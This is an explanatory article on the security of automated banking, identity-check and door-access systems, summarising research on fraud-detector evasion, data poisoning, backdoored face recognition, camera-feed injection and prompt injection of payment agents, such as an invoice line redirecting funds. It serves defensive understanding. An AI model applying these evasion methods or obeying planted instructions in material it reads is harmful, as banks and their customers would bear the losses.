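# Security of AI-controlled banking and access systems

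## What do automated bank and door systems decide, and how can they go wrong?

Banks, brokers and building managers leave many routine decisions to software trained on past examples. A bank's system scores a card payment and approves or declines it while the shopper waits. Other software opens an account when a selfie matches a passport photograph, sends orders to a stock exchange, or unlocks a door when a camera image matches a registered face. Often no person reviews the decision before the system acts. The security of these systems covers accidental failures as well as deception by thieves and fraudsters.

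### Four decisions, one chain

These systems decide whether to approve a payment, accept an identity, place a trade or open a door. In each case, a model turns an input into a score, and software compares the score with a threshold to determine the action.

When someone pays by card, the model's input includes the amount, merchant, time and device, along with aggregated features, which are figures computed from past activity, such as the card's average spending over a month. The model is a formula whose parameters the bank has fitted to old payments, each labelled honest or fraudulent. Its only output is a score from 0 to 1. Someone at the bank chooses a threshold, and ordinary code blocks payments that score at or above it and releases the rest. If the threshold is 0.90, for example, a payment that scores 0.93 is blocked.

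The scale is reversed for faces and voices, where a high score means a close match and the system accepts scores above the threshold. A trading program may buy when its forecast gain exceeds the cost of the trade by a set margin. Many electronic locks contain no learned model. They check a digital key, and the result is a yes or no instead of a score.

| Decision | Typical input | What the score measures | Action | Can anyone undo it? |
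|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a payment | Amount, merchant, device, past spending | Likelihood of fraud | Money leaves the account | Often for a card, rarely for cryptocurrency |
| Accept an identity | Face, voice, identity document | Similarity to the right person | An account opens or a login succeeds | The bank can close the account, but money may already have left |
| Place a trade | Prices, orders, news | Expected gain | An order reaches the market | Usually only by trading back at the new price |
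| Open a door | Face, phone, card or key signal | Match with an authorised person or key | The bolt retracts | Not once someone has walked in |

One chain of automated decisions often starts another. For example, a bank's system accepts an identity and opens an account, which then makes payments. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a University of Sydney survey of attacks on financial AI, centres on how a model's output triggers further automatic steps, such as blocking a transaction or rebalancing a portfolio, with few points at which a person could step in. A small early error can therefore do a lot of damage later.

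### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The system makes a false acceptance when it lets through a person, payment or order it should have stopped, and a false rejection when it stops one it should have let through. The scores of honest and dishonest cases overlap, so no threshold eliminates both errors. If the bank in the example lowers its fraud threshold from 0.90 to 0.70, it stops more fraud but also more honest shoppers, and raising it does the reverse. The bank needs a better model or better information to reduce both errors at once.

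Fraud is also rare, and this changes what an alert means. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments, which sounds accurate. The detector raises 800 true alerts. But 999,000 payments are honest, and 0.5% of those makes 4,995 false alerts. The share of alerts that concern real fraud is

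800 / (800 + 4,995) ≈ 0.14, or 14%.

Roughly six in seven alerts involve honest customers, while 200 frauds go through without an alert. With the same catch rate, the bank would have to cut its rate of wrongful flags from 0.5% to about 0.08% for half of its alerts to be genuine. It could instead raise the threshold. If the detector then flagged only 0.1% of honest payments but caught 60% of the fraud, alerts would fall from 5,795 to 1,599 and about 38% of them would be genuine, but missed frauds would double from 200 to 400.

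These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies wherever the thing to catch is rare, and it limits what human review can do. At ten minutes each, the original 5,795 alerts would take about 966 hours to check. Checking all one million payments at that pace would take roughly a hundred people a year. With enough staff, the bank can review the flagged 0.6%, but for the other payments the automatic decision stands unless somebody complains.

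Banks seem to focus human attention on riskier decisions. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter article, reports on workshops with 13 banks that use AI for fraud detection or credit scoring. The banks aimed for more human validation where the risk was higher, and said that people could intervene on real-time fraud alerts. They also saw a reduced need for manual review as a benefit of the technology. The sample is small, and the ECB warns against generalising from it.

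### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker can work on the input, the training data, the software around the model, or the person who can override it.

In an evasion attack, the attacker shapes the input so that a trained model gives the wrong result, without changing the model itself. A fraudster might keep a stolen card's payments close to its owner's habits so that the fraud score stays under the threshold. Evasion is harder in finance than in the standard laboratory demonstrations, where a researcher can alter any pixel of an image. The figures in a false company report still have to add up, and moving a market price costs money. But Zeng and colleagues point out that the attacker often doesn't need to break in, because any customer may make payments and place orders.

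In a presentation attack, someone presents a fake, such as a photo, mask or recording, to a camera, fingerprint reader or microphone in place of the real person. The usual defence is a liveness check, which tests whether the face, finger or voice comes from a live person who is present.

Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so the model can make wrong decisions even when its input looks entirely normal. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues added a few malicious examples to each round of a model's retraining. The share of wrong classifications was 0.21% at the fifth round and 0.73% at the tenth, but had reached 30% by the fifteenth. Anyone monitoring the overall error rate would have seen little change for the first ten rounds. The experiment used artificial two-dimensional data, so its results don't indicate how fast a real bank's model would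 drift.

A more targeted kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, so that the model works normally except when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. The same survey covers face recognition tests by Kutbi in which poisoning a very small share of the training images brought the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, as a study defines it) close to 100%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so a bank that tested such a model only on ordinary faces would probably approve it.

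Banks that train a shared model without pooling their customers' data face a related risk. Each bank computes changes to the model from its own data and sends only those changes to a central server. The server cannot inspect the underlying records, so a dishonest participant can send corrupted changes.

A bank's exposure to slow poisoning depends on how it updates its models. According to Singh and colleagues, none of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning by itself after deployment, which is more reassuring than the continuous retraining the survey describes. This closes the quickest route for poisoning, but a slower one remains because a bank that retrains on recent payments still takes in whatever labels those payments carry. A fraud that nobody reported enters the next training set labelled as an honest payment.

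Attackers can exploit ordinary software flaws without machine learning. A server may accept a request without checking who sent it, or an app may accept a forged "face matched" message. Some attacks exploit a bad assumption in the design. In a relay attack, thieves pass radio messages between a lock and a distant key so that the key seems to be nearby. The key and its messages are genuine, but the lock's designers wrongly took radio contact as proof that the key was close.

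An impostor can get past the system without fooling the model by persuading someone who can override it, such as a fraud analyst, a help-desk worker who resets logins, or a guard with a master key. The rarity of real fraud makes this worse because many alerts are false, and an analyst who has dismissed six false alerts in a row will tend to expect the seventh to be false too. An attacker can also cause this problem deliberately, as Zeng and colleagues note that poisoned data can overwhelm a bank's compliance staff with false alarms.

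Many failures involve no attacker. When customers change their habits, an old model begins to misjudge them. A data feed breaks, trading programs react to one another's orders, or a lock loses power and stays open or shut, depending on its design. The loss may look the same as in an attack, but the repair differs. Retraining a model will not fix a server that skips a check, and a software patch will not fix a poisoned model.

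In their survey, Zeng and colleagues divide the life of a financial AI system into three stages: training and updating, deployment and inference (when the model scores a live case), and operation with monitoring and feedback. They place poisoning in training, evasion in inference, and attacks on the workflow around the model in operation. These workflow attacks include faked faces at identity checks and planted text in systems that use language models. Because the system's decisions become training data for later models, an error that gets into the labels can remain after the model that made it is replaced. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because banks keep their data private and researchers have tried many of the defences only on simplified benchmarks.

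### AI agents and the three kinds of injection

The models described so far return a number. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by paying, trading or unlocking doors. Given the instruction "pay this month's invoices", it reads the inbox, picks out the bills, calls the bank's payment service and checks the result, choosing each step based on the result of the last. The chain still applies, but the input is now anything the agent reads, and the agent may not produce an explicit score that a bank can set a threshold on. The *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, similarly defines "agentic AI" as systems that run on large language models and carry out specific actions with a high level of autonomy, within certain rules.

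Agents have brought a confusion of terms with them, because security researchers use the word "injection" for three different attacks.

Camera-feed injection bypasses the sensor by feeding fake video or audio directly into the software. For example, an attacker can send a banking app a synthetic video that appears to come from the phone's camera. This differs from a presentation attack, in which the attacker holds a physical fake, such as a mask, up to the camera. Liveness checks that look for screen glare or the edge of a mask may miss an injection because there was no physical fake in front of the lens. The bank therefore has to verify the video's source as well as its content.

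In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an invoice might include a line saying to send the money to a different account. A human clerk would find that line strange in a bill, but a language model receives its owner's orders and the invoice as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell which parts it should obey.

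Information injection gives an agent false evidence, such as invented news, without changing its instructions. Suppose a firm has told its trading agent to sell the shares of any company that goes bankrupt, and somebody publishes a fake bankruptcy notice. The agent would follow its instructions and sell. A filter that searches for hidden commands would not catch the notice, because it contains none. The firm needs to check the bankruptcy against a second source.

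### Why it matters whether a decision can be undone

A bank can refund a disputed card payment, and the card network has procedures for recovering the money from the merchant's side. Most cryptocurrency transfers have no such procedure, so once the network has confirmed them, only the recipient can send the money back. Similarly, the owner can relock an opened door, but an intruder may already be inside.

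This difference belongs in the choice of threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank lets a fraud through, and *R* the cost of stopping an honest payment. Refusing is the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *R*, which rearranges to

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*).

If a fraudulent payment loses the bank £500 and annoying an honest customer costs it £5, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being fraudulent. If it can recover £400 of each fraud, the loss falls to £100 and the threshold rises to nearly 5%. The same model should therefore have a lower threshold for payments that cannot be recovered. The formula assumes that the score is a true probability, which the bank has to verify, and that someone can put a price on both errors. Pricing them is difficult for a front door, and a wrongful refusal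 there may do irreparable harm if it keeps someone from safety.

When an action can't be undone, designers can add some protection beforehand. They can delay a large transfer by a day or require a second person's approval. They can also set a hard limit, which is a fixed rule outside the model that it cannot override, such as a spending cap. A cap doesn't make the model more accurate, but it limits the loss from a single mistake, and a daily cap also limits the total loss if an agent repeats the mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

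### How widely banks use these systems

Pedro Machado of ECB Banking Supervision said in a keynote, included in iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026), that over 85% of the large institutions the ECB supervises use AI. That figure covers all uses, including legal analysis and IT operations. Singh and colleagues report that the shares of banks using AI for fraud detection and for credit scoring both rose between 2023 and 2024, based on data from 107 banks in 2023 and 110 in 2024. In the smaller workshop sample, banks mostly used models built from decision trees, which split cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, and used neural networks mainly for fraud detection. The EBA's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence lists fraud and money-laundering checks among the areas in which most EU banks use AI.

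The best recent evidence on autonomy is British. It comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Of 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, against 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators caution that the surveys differ in scope and respondents. The questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey:

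| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Agents that support a human decision | 80% |
| Agents that act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms, and no more than 9% expected to be using agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes within the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, which are among the largest trading firms, also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

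The 2% counts firms with broadly autonomous agents, not bank decisions made without a person. It therefore leaves out conventional fraud models, which can decline a card automatically. The regulators' 2024 survey of 118 firms came closer to measuring automated decisions. In that survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous, as reported in Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Neither survey counts individual payments or logins, and neither covers door locks.

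In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, as DIGIT reports. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety, according to 凤凰网. A faulty update from one supplier could therefore disrupt several banks on the same day, with few people at any of them able to explain why.

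## How can fraudsters get past a bank's fraud detector?

A thief with a stolen card number chooses the amount, shop and time of a payment. The bank's detector compares those choices with the card's payment history, which the thief usually can't see. Researchers have found several ways to get past such detectors in laboratory experiments. How often these methods succeed depends heavily on how much of the detector's input the attacker can see or set in the experiment.

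### Inside a card-fraud engine

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of a fraud detector. A payment arrives with a few raw features, such as its amount, time, card brand and merchant country. The bank also uses the identifiers of the card and the shop's payment terminal to look up their past transactions and compute aggregated features from them. It then checks the payment with both hand-written rules and a trained classifier. In the paper's model, the payment goes through only if both accept it, and a refusal also blocks the card. Investigators see only the most suspicious cases.

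Fraud detectors rely mostly on a customer's past transfers. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues built detectors for online transfers at an Italian bank from a handful of raw fields, including the amount, the time, the recipient's account and the network address. Their software grouped each customer's earlier transfers by recipient, country or connection, then counted, summed and averaged them over windows from one hour to thirty days. The resulting features include the number of transfers to the same account in the last 24 hours and whether the customer has paid that account before. This produced 174 candidate features, of which each detector kept about thirty.

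In ordinary testing, the six Milan detectors caught 90% to 94% of frauds, but only 12% to 21% of their alerts were correct, as expected when fraud is rare.

Commercial fraud detectors can have more layers than the targets used in academic experiments on evasion, which are much simpler, usually a single classifier and sometimes one rule. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that merges risk scores from several modules. The system then passes some orders and sends others to investigators, within limits such as a maximum number of investigations or a maximum loss to fraud, and it adapts as fraudsters change their behaviour.

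### Why this differs from fooling an image classifier

In the standard laboratory attack on image recognition, a researcher alters some pixels in a photograph and sends version after version to the classifier until the label changes. Each attempt costs almost nothing. The researcher knows every pixel in the photograph and keeps the changes too small for a person to notice.

A card thief can test a bank's fraud detector only by attempting real payments. If the detector refuses a payment, the thief can no longer use that card, and the supply of cards is limited. Lunghi and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, in which each attempt can test something new or repeat what worked before, and searching uses up cards. The thief may also have to start the search again, since banks update their models and a pattern that worked last month can stop working.

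The thief also doesn't know most of what the detector measures. Someone who bought a card number online can see the card's brand but not its average spending over the past month, so they can't tell whether an £80 payment would be routine or ten times the usual amount. Malware on the owner's phone or computer could reveal that spending history, but infecting a device is much harder than buying a card number.

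But the thief doesn't have to make a payment look normal to a person. A payment that would look absurd to a human investigator still succeeds if its score stays under the threshold, because no investigator will look at it. Attack methods designed to keep changes invisible to people are therefore more restrictive than the thief needs.

### Four routes to evasion

Lunghi and colleagues sort the known methods into four families, which differ mainly in what the attacker must have before starting.

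| Route | How it works | What the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated queries | Vary an input and watch how the decision changes | Many attempts and full knowledge of the input | Each refusal costs a card, and the history is hidden |
| Surrogate model | Train a private copy of the detector and test frauds on it first | Labelled examples of honest and fraudulent payments | Banks rarely release such data |
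| Mimicry | Copy the statistics of honest customers | Honest payments only, without fraud labels | Cannot match features computed from an unseen history |
| Reinforcement learning | Let a program learn from accepted and refused payments | A supply of cards | The early attempts often fail |

Carminati and colleagues ran the two main earlier tests, both on online banking. In 2018 they simulated an attacker who used malware to record a victim's spending and then imitated it. In 2020 they tested an attacker who trains a surrogate of the bank's detector, called an Oracle, and submits only the frauds that the surrogate accepts. The surrogate's training data can be old, or come from another bank whose customers behave similarly. Both attacks relied on malware to observe the victim, which limits how many victims a gang could reach.

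### Learning from refusals: FRAUD-RLA

FRAUD-RLA is a reinforcement-learning attack that needs neither malware nor a training set. It divides a payment *x* into three groups of features:

*x* = (*x*_c, *x*_k, *x*_u)

Here the attacker controls the features *x*_c, such as the amount, knows but can't change *x*_k, such as the card details, and doesn't know *x*_u, such as the card's history. The engine *f* returns 1 if it refuses the payment and 0 if it accepts it, so the program's reward, 1 − *f*(*x*), is one point for each accepted fraud.

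In each round, the program receives a card's known features, draws values for the features it can control from a probability distribution, submits the payment and records the reward. It then adjusts the distribution in small steps towards choices that earned rewards. It uses a standard method, proximal policy optimisation, with two neural networks that each have only two hidden layers of 32 units. The program also learns which combinations of choices work, since an amount that passes in a luxury shop might not pass elsewhere.

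The researchers tested this against two engines, one using a neural network and the other a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They paired each engine with a rule that refused any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of values in the training data. For comparison, they also ran several versions of mimicry, which had the advantage of a sample of at least 1,000 payments from the training data.

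The researchers' first dataset came from a simulator of customers and shop terminals. It is the most informative of the three because its features keep their meaning and they could hide the customer's history, the terminal's history or both. The table gives the average share of frauds accepted, counted from the first attempt.

| What the attacker cannot set or see | Neural network: first 300 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry | Random forest: first 300 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
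|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Terminal history | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Customer history | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both histories | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The last row is closest to the situation of a thief with a stolen card number. In that row, 97% of FRAUD-RLA's frauds got past the neural network, compared with 33% for the best mimicry attack. Against the random forest, the figures were 28% and 26%. For comparison, the forest missed 18% of ordinary frauds in a test without any attack.

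Before the attack, the forest and the network were both right 89% of the time, and they caught nearly the same share of frauds (81% and 82%). A bank that compared them only on past fraud would have had no reason to choose the forest over the network. Hiding the history even seems to have helped the program get past the network, perhaps because the program had fewer values to search and the few it could set were enough to change the score.

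The forest did worse on the second dataset, which holds real card payments that European customers made in September 2013. With a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown, FRAUD-RLA's success rate averaged 64% against the forest and 96% against the network. But the dataset's publishers had converted nearly all its features into anonymous mixtures of the original fields, so the researchers assigned features at random to the controllable, known and unknown groups. The third dataset consists of artificial clusters of points. On its easiest version, under the same restrictions, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time against the network and 3% against the forest.

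These attacks may be harder to carry out against a real bank, partly because they need so many attempts. If each refusal makes a card unusable, the attack on the network uses up about 60 cards in its first 300 attempts and only about 10 in the next 700. An organised group could probably obtain that many, but the attack on the forest uses up some 2,900 cards over 4,000 attempts. In these tests, the detector also doesn't change, and the program receives the result of each attempt at once. A real bank might retrain its detector during the attack, limit how often similar payments can occur, or notice a run of odd refusals. Lunghi and colleagues list several such obstacles, including features that come in categories instead of numbers, and they don't regard the program as an immediate threat to any working system.

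The researchers balanced their data so that about half the payments were fraudulent, which makes the detector look better than it would at a real bank. The published accuracy figures imply that the forest wrongly flagged about 4% of honest payments. Fraud is so rare in practice that, at that rate, false alerts would far outnumber true ones. A bank would have to raise the threshold for flagging payments, and would then miss more fraud even without an attack.

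### Attacks that carry over between models

Attacking through a surrogate model works only if a fraud that fools the attacker's copy also fools the bank's model. Fok, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Foe for Fraud* (2025), using 284,807 European card payments from 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. They trained a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Then they took the frauds it had caught and shifted every feature by the same amount, each in the direction that made the model more likely to misjudge the payment. The share of frauds caught fell from 92% to 56%, and larger shifts did not lower it further. When they gave 36 of the altered frauds to a random forest trained on the same data, 34 fooled it too.

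The paper's 94% transfer rate is based on those 34 cases. The test data contained about 98 frauds, so roughly a third of them got past both models. The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew the first model completely and had the second model's training data.

A more serious problem is that the attack changed values a shopper has no means of setting. As in the real data used for FRAUD-RLA, 28 of the 30 features are anonymous mixtures of the original fields. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the attack moved all 28 by about 2.2 units at once, while the amount went only from 19.73 to 17.53. It isn't clear that any possible payment would produce those values. The experiment is good evidence that two very different models can share a weakness, but it doesn't show whether a thief could exploit it.

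Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FraudBench*, using neural detectors and public financial datasets. They first ran an unrestricted attack and discarded any altered record that could not exist, such as one for a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Next, they repaired the record after each step of the attack to keep it closer to a possible one. Finally, they also froze the fields that a customer can't edit. The counts below show how many altered records were valid and changed the detector's verdict, averaged over three runs.

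| Limits on the attack | Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | Loans (Lending Club) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible records discarded afterwards | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Records repaired during the attack | 93.7 | 17.0 | 2,071.0 |
| Only fields the attacker controls, with repair | 4.3 | 13.0 | 2,832.3 |

Each test set held roughly 12,000 to 27,000 records, so the realistic attack almost never worked on payments but remained a serious threat for loans. Borrowers can restate their income or ask for a different amount, and the loan model evidently relied on such fields. The payment model relied more on information that customers couldn't change. The loan count rose in the last row because each kind of attack changed about 2,830 verdicts, but only 73% of the earlier changes came from valid records.

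Evasion works when the attacker can set the features that drive the score, which explains much of the disagreement between studies. A single success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which features those were. Lunghi and colleagues draw a similar lesson for defence and are studying classifiers that prioritise features an attacker can't see or control.

The *FraudBench* figures have limits. The loan data concern people who failed to repay, which isn't the same as fraud. The attack took only ten small steps, so a more patient attacker might do better on the payment data. It also didn't measure how much money each change would cost the attacker. The benchmark weakens any general claim that tree-based models are safer, because a model built from decision trees was less robust than the neural network under an unrestricted attack that used repeated queries on the online payment data.

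### Detectors that analyse networks of accounts

A money launderer's transfers may look ordinary individually but suspicious together, for example when money leaves an account and returns through several others. Some detectors treat accounts as points and transfers as arrows between them, and use a graph neural network to score each transfer based on the activity around it. Changing the amount of a transfer may not help a launderer much against such a detector, but sending the money through different accounts might.

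In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) tested whether criminals could evade a fraud detector by redirecting illicit transfers. They ran the test at Delft University of Technology on synthetic bank data from IBM. Their attacker could replace the recipient of an illicit transfer with another account involved in laundering, but could not change the sender, amount or time, or alter honest transfers. An optimisation program chose which transfers to redirect.

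The researchers measured the damage with PR-AUC, which summarises how well a detector ranks illicit transfers above honest ones across all thresholds, with 1 as a perfect score. Redirecting up to 5% of the illicit transfers lowered PR-AUC by less than 5%, while redirecting up to half of them lowered it by as much as a fifth. Random redirection did much less harm, so the damage came from choosing the right transfers and destinations.

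A fifth is a substantial loss, but the attacker in this experiment knew the trained model, the whole network of transfers and the correct label of each one. The attacker could also use any account that had sent or received an illicit transfer, as though all the launderers in the data worked together. A real gang controls fewer accounts and sees only its own part of the network. But it may be able to learn which routes attract attention without knowing the model, by noticing which of its accounts banks question or freeze.

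### Poisoning through retraining

A missed fraud that nobody reports can also make the next one easier. At the next retraining, the classifier learns from it as an example of honest behaviour, which may make it more likely to accept similar frauds. The fraud also becomes part of the customer's payment history. After one unnoticed transfer of €400 to a new account, that account is no longer new, so the next transfer to it looks less unusual even if the model hasn't changed.

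An attacker doesn't need access to the training database, but does need a first fraud to get past the detector. Paladini and colleagues designed their Milan experiments around this kind of attacker. They used two sets of real transfers from the same bank, 583,920 from 2012–13 and 470,950 from 2014–15, which bank experts had checked for fraud. A third file with real frauds contained only 627 transfers, so the researchers generated most of the frauds themselves, up to about 1% of the total.

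Researchers simulated two months of attacks on thirty customers. The attacker trained a surrogate model of the detector on older data, used it to select transfers that resembled each victim's habits, and raised the sums after each success. The bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. The simulation included three types of attacker: one with full knowledge of the detector, one who knew its features and retraining schedule, and one who supposedly knew nothing.

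Attackers with limited knowledge stole between about €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the detector and on how greedy they were. Their surrogate model rejected about nine in ten of the frauds they devised, and the bank's detector accepted between 49% and 83% of those they submitted. The detector eventually caught at least one fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, often after money had been stolen. An attacker with full knowledge was never caught and took up to €1,029,231. Attackers who knew the features and the schedule did not consistently do better than those who knew nothing.

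However, the attacker who supposedly knew "nothing" still had malware on every victim's device, older data from the same bank and a surrogate that computed its features the same way the bank did. The experiment also assumes that a victim is safe only once the detector raises an alert. In practice, many customers would see the losses on their statements and report them, since the sums stolen average from €1,400 to nearly €13,000 per victim over two months. The bank could then correct the labels and stop the poisoning.

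It is also unclear from the results how much the model itself had shifted. The frauds that entered the records made up only one or two in every ten thousand transfers, and weekly and fortnightly retraining led to similar losses in most cases. The attackers' weekly takings grew, but they had deliberately raised the sums. The change in each victim's history may have helped the attackers as much as the change in the classifier did.

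Zeng and colleagues' survey of financial AI describes a later experiment on insurance claims by Kure and colleagues (2025), in which reversing 5% of the training labels cut the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%. This attack used hundreds of times the share of bad labels used in Milan, and it requires someone who can edit the labels directly, such as an insider. The survey's other poisoning experiments involve price forecasts, images, cloud services and artificial data, and none repeats the Milan test on a bank's payment records.

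### Training a detector on the attacks it may face

The most successful defence in these studies is adversarial training, in which the bank creates examples of disguised fraud, labels them as fraud and adds them to the training data.

In the Milan version, the bank first trains its detector as usual. Software then picks legitimate transfers at random and changes details that a thief would find hard to reproduce, such as the recipient's account and the network address, but keeps the amount and time, so that each altered transfer resembles a careful fraud. The software marks the altered transfers that the detector wrongly accepts as fraud and trains the detector again with them. The bank repeats this procedure each time it retrains the detector. The table gives the average amount stolen from the thirty customers by the attacker with the least knowledge, across the three levels of greed.

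| Detector | No defence | With adversarial training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | €186,700 | €1,300 | 99% |
| Random forest | €54,700 | €3,800 | 93% |
| Support vector machine | €290,800 | €25,000 | 91% |
| Logistic regression | €256,500 | €63,000 | 75% |
| Neural network | €266,800 | €113,900 | 57% |
| Forest combined with an anomaly detector | €52,800 | €49,500 | 6% |

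Most of the gain from the defence came from stopping the first fraud against each customer. Once one fraud got through, later ones were harder to catch, and in one run losses with the combined detector were 32% higher than without the defence. Against an attacker who knew everything, including the defence, losses fell by 18% to 84%, but the detector still caught almost no one.

Honest customers are also affected, because the number of false alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. With an increase of that size, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest transfers would flag between 5.7% and 9.1%.

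The choice of practice examples also matters a lot. Paladini and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training from image recognition that adds small, calculated changes to the features. Against the least informed attacker, the neural network's fraud losses were 13% higher with this training than with no defence. Filters that search the training data for unusual records didn't help consistently either, because the attacker had designed these frauds to look normal.

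The newer studies support adversarial training too. On the *FraudBench* loan data, it raised the PR-AUC under realistic attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about the undefended model's score without an attack. It also helped on both payment datasets, whereas trimming extreme input values didn't reliably help. In the Delft experiments, training on redirected transfers limited the loss to roughly what random redirection had caused before, even when the attacker redirected half the illicit transfers. Accuracy without an attack changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. But in both studies, the researchers trained and tested the detector with the same attack method. A bank can't count on a thief using that method, as the borrowed version's failure in Milan illustrates.

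### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a criminal group that trained a program against a bank's detector or set out to poison one. Most of the frauds the researchers used to test their attacks were synthetic.

Simpler forms of adaptation are well established. Heijmans and colleagues note that launderers split large transfers to stay below reporting limits and pass money through intermediary accounts. AU10TIX, which sells identity checks, has reported groups that submit slightly different versions of a synthetic identity to find out which ones pass, then use those on many platforms at once. This is the query method in practice, although it targets account opening instead of payments, and AU10TIX has a commercial interest in the threat. Amazon's decision to build an engine that adapts to fraudsters also suggests that they change their behaviour in response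 to detection.

However, earlier research cited by Lunghi and colleagues found that most fraudsters seem to ignore the owner's habits when they first use a stolen card. Thieves who don't bother to imitate the customer are unlikely to be training reinforcement-learning programs, at least while simpler methods still work.

Banks' records of refused payments are better evidence of deliberate evasion than loss totals are. A thief who is learning from refusals should leave a series of failed attempts on different cards, each a little closer to the pattern that finally works. Loss totals, such as the $33.41 billion in worldwide card fraud that *FraudBench* reports for 2024, don't separate deliberate evasion from fraud that detectors simply missed.

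## How are face and voice checks at banks deceived?

A new account has no spending history, so a fraud detector has little data to judge it by. An account in a stranger's name also hides who receives stolen money. Banks try to keep impostors out by checking applicants' faces through a phone camera, and some recognise existing customers by voice over the telephone. Both checks compare a new image or recording with one the bank already trusts, and a good enough fake can pass either.

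### From passport to open account

A remote identity check usually has four steps. First, the applicant photographs a passport or identity card. Software reads the printed details, checks that they agree with one another and looks for signs of tampering. Some apps also read the document's chip, which holds the portrait and the issuing country's digital signature, so a forger can't swap the portrait without invalidating the signature.

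Next comes the face match. The applicant takes a selfie, and a neural network turns the selfie and the document portrait into two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, usually with several hundred entries each. Its developers have trained it on many photographs so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists. Software then computes a similarity score, often the cosine of the angle between the lists:

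*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Identical lists score 1, and lists from two strangers usually score much lower. The bank accepts the match if the score is above a threshold, such as 0.6. It can't require a score close to 1, because the passport photo may be nine years old and the applicant may have grown a beard since.

The third step is the liveness check. Some checks examine the selfie for the texture of paper or the glare of a screen, while others ask the applicant to turn their head. Finally, decision software combines the results with other information, such as whether the same phone has applied before. It then opens the account, refuses the application or passes the case to an employee.

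Banks can also add steps that don't involve the face. When the large Dutch bank ABN AMRO introduced sign-up by phone, it asked for a photo of an identity document, a selfie and a transfer of €0.01 through the payment system iDEAL, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. The transfer shows that the applicant can use an existing bank account, and another bank has presumably identified that account's holder. An impostor with a perfect fake face would still need such an account, but the step adds little unless the bank compares the account holder's name with the applicant's.

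### Why a perfect copy should match

Developers usually measure a face matcher's false acceptances by comparing pictures of different people. If only one such pair in 100,000 matches, a thief who presents their own face with a stolen passport will almost always fail. But the figure doesn't apply to a thief who presents a picture of the passport's owner, because a matcher that rejected a perfect copy of the owner's face would also reject the owner.

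The chance that the bank accepts a fake is therefore

P(accepted) = P(match) × P(passes liveness, given a match).

A good copy of a customer's face or voice almost always passes the matcher, so nearly all the protection has to come from the liveness check, and a more accurate matcher barely helps. Suppose that 3% of fakes pass the liveness check. A thief who makes 20 independent attempts would then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The bank can reduce that by improving the check and by limiting attempts per document and per phone. Real attempts aren't independent, however, because a thief who finds a fake that works will probably make the next ones the same way, and may then succeed far more than 3% of the time.

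A copy of a face doesn't have to be perfect to pass. The match threshold has to allow for ageing, make-up and bad lighting, so a picture that blends the thief's face with the victim's may also be accepted.

### Fakes in front of the camera and fakes behind it

A presentation attack puts a fake in front of the camera. Camera-feed injection bypasses the camera, for example by using a virtual camera, which is a program that other software treats as a real camera. Defences that work well against one of these attacks may do nothing against the other.

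| Defence | What it checks | Against a photo, screen or mask | Against injected video |
|---|---|---|---|
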